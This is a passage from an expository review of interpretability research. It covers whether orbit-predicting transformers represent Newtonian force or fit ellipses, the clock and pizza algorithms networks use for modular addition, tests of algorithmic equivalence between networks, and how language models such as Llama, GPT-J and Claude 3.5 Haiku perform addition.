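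2. Calculate the ellipse's half-length, a = p/(1 − e²), and its half-width, b = a√(1 − e²).
3. Move the planet along the ellipse until the line from the star has swept out the same area as in the last interval. Kepler found that this line sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

A Newton-type procedure needs only the last two positions, along with the star's mass M and the gravitational constant G:

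1. Calculate the distance r.
2. Calculate the acceleration, which has size GM/r² and points towards the star.
3. Double the latest position, subtract the one before, and add Δt² times the acceleration.

The last step has the same form as the rule for predicting a falling ball's next height, except that the gravitational pull changes as the planet moves.

Suppose GM = 1 and a planet on a circle of radius 1 has passed through (0.980, −0.199), (1, 0) and (0.980, 0.199) at time intervals of 0.2. The Kepler-type procedure finds c = d = 0 and p = 1, which is the correct circle, and puts the next position at (0.9211, 0.3894). The Newton-type procedure gives (0.9209, 0.3894). It is slightly off because it treats the force as constant during each step, and the error shrinks with shorter steps.

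The ellipse's size, shape and orientation stay the same throughout the orbit, while the force changes from step to step. Like a fielder following Chapman's rule, the Kepler-type procedure gives the right answer without representing the force that produces the motion.

### Testing a network for Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, recorded either every week or every six months. The researchers cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun in each direction, and trained the network to predict the bin of the next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

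Either procedure could produce this accuracy. The simulation left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. It calculated the planets' positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the network could learn the force from a few examples. They reasoned that it should be able to if it already represented masses, positions and velocities, because the force is a simple function of them. They fine-tuned the network (that is, trained it further) to predict the force, using the true values at 1 per cent of the recorded points in our solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the other points.

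In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for other systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they applied the same method to the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

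The evidence from Vafa and colleagues supports the conclusion that whatever the network used to predict orbits didn't help it learn the force. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law. A network that fitted ellipses would apply one law to every orbit without having a force to reuse.

The comparison also favoured the simple program, which received the masses directly. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet's orbit doesn't, so the network couldn't work out that mass from positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data.

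### Reading the force without retraining

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning itself caused much of the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's layers had made the force much easier for a linear probe to recover.

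Internò and colleagues point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, while the original training data covered a wide range. After fine-tuning, the activations carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star. For Jupiter, the predicted forces mostly pointed away from the Sun. A network that does badly on the fine-tuning test may therefore have lost information about the force during the test.

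This doesn't show that the network used Newton's law to predict orbits. Symbolic regression on the probe's readings produced a formula with a 1/r² term, but the formula added that term to an extra term in distance and the star's mass, instead of multiplying the masses together. The probe also did poorly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and its force estimates for Uranus were off by about 70 per cent.

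A more general problem is that, for given masses, the force depends only on the planet's current position. On a circular orbit, the force is the position multiplied by a negative constant, so a linear probe that can read the position can also read the force. Any network that predicts orbits needs the position, whichever procedure it uses.

### Bins, noise and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the network's design, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each bin by its own list of numbers. These lists start out random, so the network has to learn where the bins lie relative to one another, even that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the lists with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit reconstructed by the probe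 appeared as four fuzzy clumps.

Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", because a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances, let alone forces. That seems too strong, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have had accurate positions available in some form. Internò and colleagues also found that the force became easier to read in deeper layers.

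The bins do make the map harder to learn, though. In small transformers trained on oscillating positions, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error, 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. By this formula, a model with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

The simplest fix is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to errors that build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions. These errors often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect ones. When they tuned both the noise and the number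 of bins, ordinary numbers beat bins at every amount of training data.

Even then, the network didn't represent the force precisely. It did so only when the researchers shortened its context length, the number of past positions it can use at once, to two. They chose two because Newton's procedure needs no more. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's half-length, half-width and direction:

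| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the context length increased from 2 to 100, it became steadily easier to read the ellipse from the network and harder to read the force. Networks with longer contexts also made better long-range forecasts.

The training noise that made ordinary numbers workable may also help explain why a long context favours ellipses over Newton's procedure. The noise level that worked best had a spread of 0.1 in each coordinate. A Newton-type step doubles the latest position and subtracts the one before, which increases that spread to √5 × 0.1, or about 0.22. A planet on a circle of radius 1 moves only about 0.2 per step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 noisy positions, however, averages out most of the noise.

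### What the probe scores leave open

The contrast between the two networks is real evidence, since the share of the force's variation that the probe misses is about a hundred times smaller in the short-context network. But Liu and colleagues used only probes and reported no interventions, so they didn't show that either network uses the variables it encodes.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that a probe can mislead by relying on a direction the network ignores, since in a limited sample even such a direction will correlate slightly with the quantity of interest. Information can also be easiest to read in layers other than those where it matters most. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in one video-generating model, physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers, but disrupting the early layers had the strongest effect on the physics of the generated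 scene.

It is also unclear how high a score has to be to show that a network has learned Newton's law. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, as evidence that a network has learned the core of the law. Liu and colleagues report an R² of about 0.9 for the force in a network that they think fits ellipses instead.

The short-context network is the harder one to interpret. All of Liu and colleagues' planets orbit a star of the same mass, and their positions are recorded at the same time interval, so any two successive positions determine the whole orbit. From two positions, a network could work out the ellipse and follow it, or calculate the force and step forward, and its predictions would be practically the same. Limiting the context to two positions therefore doesn't determine which procedure the network uses. Testing it with a heavier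 star or a push to the planet wouldn't show which one it uses either, because the network would still receive only two positions and both procedures would turn them into the same prediction.

An intervention could test whether the network uses the force it encodes to predict positions. If it does, doubling the encoded force for a planet on the circle of radius 1, without changing the encoded positions, should move the next predicted position 0.04 closer to the star. If the prediction doesn't change, the encoded force is probably a by-product.

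Researchers have made similar edits in models of moving objects. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested video generators that would have shown a ball rolling left. Pushing their activations along a probe's direction made the ball roll right far more often than a control edit did. This shows that the direction affects the motion, but not how the generator computes it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses an edit more like a push in mid-flight, changing a recurrent network's internal state once and then leaving the network to continue the altered motion by itself.

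### A heavier star, a new law and a push

With a long context, changes to the planet's world can be informative. Suppose the star becomes twice as heavy and a planet circles it at radius 1. The planet now moves 0.283 radians per step instead of 0.2. Different procedures would handle this differently:

| Procedure | Next predicted position |
|---|---|
| Newton-type, with the old GM stored | 0.04 too far from the star |
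| Kepler-type, with the pace taken from the swept area | Correct |
| Kepler-type, with the pace calculated from the old GM | 0.083 behind the planet |

A Newton-type procedure that estimated the star's mass from the record would also give the correct answer, so a correct prediction wouldn't show which procedure the transformer uses. We would learn much more from either of the two characteristic errors.

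If a star's pull on its planets grew in proportion to distance, as a spring's does, the planets would still move in ellipses, but with the star at the centre instead of at a focus. A procedure that could fit any ellipse would keep working, but one that assumed the star was at a focus would fail, and so would a force calculation with the inverse-square law built in.

Networks often predict poorly after such changes. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) describes models trained on groups of five bodies under a single kind of force, such as gravity, drag or springs. All predicted these cases well, but their errors rose substantially when several forces acted together.

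A sudden push can test how much the network's predictions depend on older positions. Suppose a planet on the circle of radius 1 speeds up by 10 per cent, which puts it on an ellipse that reaches out to 1.53. A Newton-type procedure that uses the last two positions misses the next position by 0.02 and then predicts correctly again. A procedure that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions stays wrong for much longer, because most of those positions still lie on the old circle. As with the spring that stiffens midway, a slow recovery would rule out a calculation from the last two positions, but it would not show that the network fits an ellipse, because a network that averaged many positions before calculating a force would also recover slowly.

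### Mechanics learned and mechanics built in

Research on video also suggests that networks can predict motion without the variables a physicist would choose. A physics simulator usually keeps a few separate variables for each object, including its velocity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed large networks trained to fill in missing parts of videos. Probes could read a ball's acceleration as early in the network as its velocity, so the networks apparently didn't derive one from the other. The networks spread the ball's direction of motion over so many dimensions that changing it meant editing dozens at once.

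Another approach is to build the physics into the network. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes Physics-JEPA, which predicts the motion of pendulums and springs from images. Its visual part is a JEPA, a type of network that predicts a summary of the next image instead of its pixels. Physics-JEPA estimates the object's position and velocity from two images, then passes these to a mechanics module that calculates the rest of the motion in steps of a twentieth of a second.

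Most of the mechanics was built in. For a single pendulum or spring, with position q and velocity v, the module assumes that the energy is

E = ½v² + V(q)

and that the acceleration is minus the slope of V. A standard numerical method then carries the position and velocity forward. For a double pendulum, Christou and colleagues also supplied the masses and lengths of the arms. The module learned only V and, where there was friction, its strength, and it learned them from positions, velocities and accelerations that the simulator provided. Physics-JEPA therefore solves equations explicitly by design, and nobody needs a probe to find out.

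In 20-second forecasts of a simple pendulum's angle, the module reduced the typical error from 0.88 radians to 0.22. The visual part learned no mechanics from it, since its own forecasts were identical with and without the module. The energy formula also seems to account for little of the gain. In a matched comparison, the module with the formula had an error of 0.21 radians, and one that predicted the acceleration directly had an error of 0.25.

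The module lost its advantage when gravity changed. With gravity halved, its error for the simple pendulum was 0.99 radians, slightly worse than the visual forecasts' 0.92, and increasing gravity by half gave a similar result. The learned curve V included the strength of gravity, and two images aren't enough to show that it has changed. For a pendulum with friction, the module kept a clear advantage, though its errors were larger than before.

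Christou and colleagues also trained transformers on 100,000 planetary orbits, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate. Some of the transformers also had to report the planet's angular momentum, which a Kepler-type procedure can use. Angular momentum is proportional to the rate at which the line from the star to the planet sweeps out area. The extra task improved orbit forecasts in all five pairs of training runs and cut the average squared error from 0.86 to 0.14, in units of the squared distance between the Earth and the Sun. In a separate set of three runs, reporting the force instead increased the average error, but the results varied too much between runs to conclude that it does harm.

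The researchers got their best forecasts in the main comparison by giving the network information about the bodies' relative positions and motion. This cut the error by more than two-thirds compared with a similar network without that information. Yet in both networks, a linear probe for the planet's acceleration did barely better than always guessing zero.

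## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The task has so few possible inputs that researchers can test a network on all of them, whereas they can only sample the behavior of a network that predicts orbits, which has endlessly many.

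### A network that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

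The network stores each input number as a list of 128 values, its embedding. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings arrange the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360ka/113 degrees, so each number is k places further round than the one before. The network mainly uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add two numbers at angles A and B, it combined their coordinates using two identities from trigonometry:

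cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then scored every possible answer as cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle, and added up the scores from the five circles. One circle with frequency 1 would leave little margin for error, since an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 and the correct one 1. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the off-by-one answer scores −2 and the correct one 5.

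Scores of this form accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These interventions show that the network depends on the five circles, but they don't show how it multiplies the coordinates. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the layer of simple units after attention carries out this step.

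### Two ways to add 5 and 9

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that very similar networks can learn a different procedure. They called Nanda's procedure the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both start by placing the inputs on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 5 is 150° clockwise from 12, and 9 is 270° clockwise from 12.

The clock procedure adds the angles to get 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The trigonometric identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866, which are the coordinates of the point at 60° on the rim.

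The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points instead. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is at 210°, halfway from the centre to the rim. That is the direction of 7, but the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on a single line through the centre, running from 1 to 7:

| Pair | Answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 30° | 1 |
| 3 and 11 | 2 | 30° | 0.5 |
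| 5 and 9 | 2 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 7 and 7 | 2 | 210° | 1 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |

Each of the 12 answers has its own line, 15° from the next, and the lines divide the pizza into 24 slices. The network has to identify which line the midpoint is on, regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint falls. Doubling the midpoint's angle achieves this, since 30° doubles to 60° and 210° doubles to 420°, which is the same direction.

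A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For the midpoint of 5 and 9, subtracting the absolute value of the vertical coordinate from that of the horizontal coordinate gives 0.183. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.354. The point (0.183, 0.354) lies at about 63°, and the nearest hour is 2. Units that replace negative values with 0 can easily compute absolute values, so the pizza procedure never has to multiply one input by the other.

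The pizza procedure fails when the inputs lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which is on all 12 lines. 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, as do 3 and 9, although the answers for these pairs are 10 and 12. The procedure gives each answer the clock's score multiplied by |cos((A − B)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor is 0.5 for 5 and 9. For 1 and 7 it is 0, so every answer gets the same score.

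The network therefore needs other frequencies, and on a 12-hour clock they can't all be odd, because 1 and 7 are opposite at every odd frequency. Frequency 2 puts both numbers, and so their midpoint, at 60°. If the network favours the answer on the opposite side of the original clock face, at 240°, it correctly gets 8. Frequency 2 puts 4 and 10 at 240°, and the same rule correctly gives 2. This rule is wrong for pairs that are close together, such as 1 and 1, which the original circle handles best. Giving the second circle half the original circle's weight is enough to make the combined scores right for every pair. Zhong and colleagues found such extra circles in a trained network and called them "accompanying pizzas".

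Their networks used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, though some are close. Numbers that differ by 10 have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre on the circle with frequency 3, but 0.93 from it on the circle with frequency 17. The network used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The network's accuracy was above 90 per cent with three circles but fell to 32.8 per cent when the researchers kept only one.

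### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant. Standard attention weights the inputs according to what they are, which gives the network a way to multiply them. Constant attention can only add them with fixed weights.

One of their metrics, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly small changes to the two numbers' embeddings affect an answer's score. The pizza procedure begins by averaging the embeddings, so the two effects should match. In the clock procedure, each input's effect depends on the other input, and the effects generally differ. A perfect match scores 1. The network with constant attention scored 0.99, and the standard one scored 0.33.

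Their other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the network's score for the correct answer. Under the pizza procedure, this score depends on the difference between the inputs, so it should vary little among pairs with the same difference. The measure is close to 0 if the difference explains nearly all the variation in the score and close to 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

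They also fitted both formulas to the scores that the constant-attention network gave when it had only one circle. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 per cent, so even the wrong formula can fit quite well. In theory, if the scores follow one formula exactly, the other can account for up to 8/π², or 81 per cent, of their variation. Nanda and colleagues reported 95 per cent for the clock formula, which is too high for scores that follow the pizza formula exactly.

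To find out what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set somewhere between constant and standard. Networks closer to constant attention mostly learned the pizza procedure, and those closer to standard attention learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed attention closer to standard to learn the clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width strengthening the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

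However, the choice between clock and pizza covers only a minority of the networks. About a third of the one-layer transformers (34 per cent) and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones arranged their embeddings in good enough circles to count. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those unexplained.

### One template for both procedures

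McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that a single algorithm lies behind this variety. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 5 + 9 on the clock in two easier steps. The sum leaves 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer must be 2, the only number on both lists.

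Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't split into factors, but McCracken and colleagues point out that a circle still provides approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on it. The nearest neighbours of 2 are 9 and 54 with frequency 17, and 22 and 41 with frequency 3. A unit can respond to a group of nearby answers on one circle, and a network that combines enough circles can identify the correct answer.

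They found this structure in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every unit was close to a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for each number. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves did not lower accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score beats every other by more than a tenth of its own value. Eight are enough for a modulus of 5,900. The numbers of frequencies in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve closely, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. Those use every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. The researchers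 don't know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this.

Their claim is compatible with the one it seems to contradict. They compare their algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the same features in very different ways. The template requires a neural network to place the inputs on circles, pick out groups of nearby answers and combine several frequencies. A network can fit the template whether it multiplies coordinates or averages points. Methods that don't fit include looking up each pair in a table, and ordinary addition followed by subtracting 12 if the sum is too large.

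### Does the same shape mean the same algorithm?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that networks with constant attention and networks with standard attention implement the same algorithm, and that their activations have equivalent geometry and topology. A shape's topology is the set of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes.

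They examined the inputs to the first layer after attention. If attention had already done the clock's multiplication, these inputs would lie on a circle, with all pairs that have the same answer at the same point. But even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, the inputs formed a filled disc, as the midpoints between points on a circle do. For one frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of their variation. In a third type of network, which has no attention and receives the two embeddings side by side, the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and took up four dimensions.

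The difference comes from how the units respond to the two numbers. The input to a unit is roughly

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of the two numbers excite it most. If the phases are equal in every unit, the inputs form a disc. If they are independent, the inputs form a torus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequency that each unit ends up with to its random starting weights.

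The phases also help explain the two sets of scores. Suppose each unit contributes to an answer's score with a weight of cos(C + φ + ψ), as in McCracken and colleagues' model. Averaging over many units with equal phases gives the pizza scores, including the factor |cos((A − B)/2)|. If the phases are independent, this factor disappears and the average gives the clock scores. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with independent phases becomes almost certain to answer correctly as the number of units grows. Such a network has no attention and never directly multiplies the inputs' coordinates, so clock-like scores don't show that a network follows the clock's steps. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues similarly conclude that the measures used by Zhong and colleagues only detect whether the phases are equal.

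The disc is strong evidence that standard attention does not carry out the clock's multiplication cleanly. The evidence that the two kinds of network are the same is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the clock's circle can't occur, but their proof assumes that each unit receives a simple sum of two waves, which already excludes multiplication. They found that this assumption holds for most units, but in networks with standard attention, a few units also received a wave that depends on A + B, which the clock's multiplication produces.

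Their statistics also show a difference that the researchers play down in the text. They measured how far apart the types of network were in several respects, with 0 meaning identical. Constant and standard attention were only 0.03 apart in where the units' activity peaked, while the two most different types were 0.29 apart. But constant and standard attention were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, which the researchers label a "very strong difference" in their table.

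Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all these networks approximate the same map from a torus to a circle, by different routes. But a map from two positions on a circle to the position of their sum is modular addition. Any network that does the task must approximate it in some form, so at this level the networks are only weakly equivalent. The routes differ in their intermediate variables. For 5 and 9, the clock procedure computes a point on the rim at 60° and the pizza procedure computes a midpoint at 210°, so the procedures are not strongly equivalent.

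Clock and pizza are therefore one algorithm at the level of McCracken's template and two at the level of individual steps. The lower level matters for predicting what happens when someone alters the network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The template alone doesn't predict this. The trained networks don't divide as neatly as the procedures, since even a network that scores like a clock can begin with something close to a pizza.

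Networks that use the same algorithm can also respond differently to damage. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a modulus of 31 under different learning rules. In all the networks that grokked, their checks indicated the same circle-based procedure, not the alternative that Zhong and colleagues had described. One rule concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 units, while another spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks held up better when the researchers deleted units at random, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Evans proposed using patterns of learning and forgetting to find out what a speaker tacitly knows, but such patterns can differ between networks that use the same algorithm.

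### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

All of this work compares networks with an algorithm that someone has already described. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. Because several algorithms can fit one network, the researchers compare whole families of networks. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

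To compare networks X and Y, the procedure is:

1. Make a variant of X by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether X's activations are more similar to the variant's or to Y's. Two networks count as similar if weighted sums of each one's activations can closely reproduce the other's.
3. Do the same with X and Y swapped, and repeat the whole comparison many times with new variants.

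If X and Y share an algorithm, Y is in effect another variant of X, so Y and X's own variant should each be the closer match to X about half the time, which gives an agreement score of 1. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always the closer match.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known solutions. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks whether the gaps between neighbours are equal, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two solutions look for duplicates without sorting, for example by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. They turned each solution into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with different sizes and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks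 were at least 96 per cent accurate.

Agreement was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different solutions in the sorting family, which means that a network's own variant was the closer match roughly 79 per cent of the time. It averaged 0.01 between the two families, which means that the network's own variant was almost always the closer match. The test therefore detected both the sorting step that four of the solutions share and the differences in their later steps.

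The researchers also applied it to language models that had to work out which of two people received something. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Agreement averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models agreed more than expected with particular GPT-2 models, and the researchers aren't sure why.

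The test's result depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove that if we may describe networks at any level of detail, all networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because we can describe each as a single step from input to answer. In their procedure, the user makes this choice by deciding which alterations count as harmless. A user who allowed any method of checking the sorted list would treat all four sorting solutions as one algorithm.

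The same choice would decide how the test handled modular addition, which they did not try. Weighted sums can turn the torus into the disc by adding its coordinates in pairs, but they can't turn the disc back into the torus. The test requires similarity in both directions, so it would tend to separate networks with these two shapes. But if the user counted changes to the phases as harmless, a network with a disc could have variants with a torus, and the test would no longer reliably separate the two kinds of network.

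## Addition in language models: rules of thumb, trigonometry and self-reports

The networks in the last section learned only modular addition. Language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text. Two research groups looked inside nearly the same language models and described how the models add very differently, one as a large collection of heuristics and the other as trigonometry.

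### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was a single token, the piece of text that a language model reads or writes in one step, so the models had to produce the whole answer at once.

To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers replaced each part's activations in turn with those from a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. There, neurons in the middle and late layers gradually made the answer more likely.

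In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to solve the arithmetic problems correctly, and most of them responded to a simple pattern. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a particular remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score for the correct answer, 158, and together make it the highest.

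An automatic check matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one of these patterns. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The models depend on these neurons, but the labels may not describe everything the neurons do. A neuron could pass the check with an overlap of just over 60 per cent between its activity and a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the patterns by eye, which they acknowledge favours rules people find easy to recognise.

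### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts with how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right between 77 and 98 per cent of the time. The activations for a number were close to a combination of a position on a straight line and positions on four circles. The position on the line increases with the number, while the positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole combination a helix too.

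As in modular addition, a model can add numbers on such circles by adding their angles. For 36 + 59:

| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

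Here too, several circles leave more margin for error than one, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with ten numbers but only 3.6° apart on the circle with a hundred.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with a helix fitted to another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer 86 per cent as much as inserting that number's real activations did. A polynomial with the same number of terms reached 37 per cent. The researchers also replaced the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons with fitted waves, and the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its original performance. Replacement is a more demanding test than deletion because the new inputs contain only what the theory predicts.

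Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J perform the central step, turning the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities of the clock procedure, and they call the method a clock. But finding the sum on a circle doesn't establish this, because the pizza procedure also ends with scores for points on a circle. They accept that a model may use other methods alongside the clock, especially Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer.

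### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 repeats its activity every ten numbers, so it can be described as a remainder heuristic or as a wave on the ten-number circle. The line and the hundred-number circle represent approximate size, as the range heuristics do. The match isn't perfect, because the activity of a neuron that responds only between 150 and 180 changes more abruptly than any single wave. The fitted waves also lose a quarter of the performance, which is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' argument that waves are only part of a more complex mechanism.

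In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that fit both descriptions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Although the model represents the months on a circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a clock with 12 places. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle of a different size.

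The interventions support this. When the researchers copied the part of the activations that holds the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from months to plain addition produced 14 or 114 in over 60 per cent of cases. 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle in the table, so the circles don't distinguish them. The researchers could also change the month the model gave by moving the activations around the circles, using probes trained only on plain addition. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so the model probably uses other information too.

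Neither account has to hold for every model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether the circles appear.

### One path for the size, another for the last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a complete addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model using millions of "features", patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, and followed how the features affected one another. For 36 + 59 they found two main paths:

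- The size path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95, so that is the answer. The estimate can be rough because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right one.

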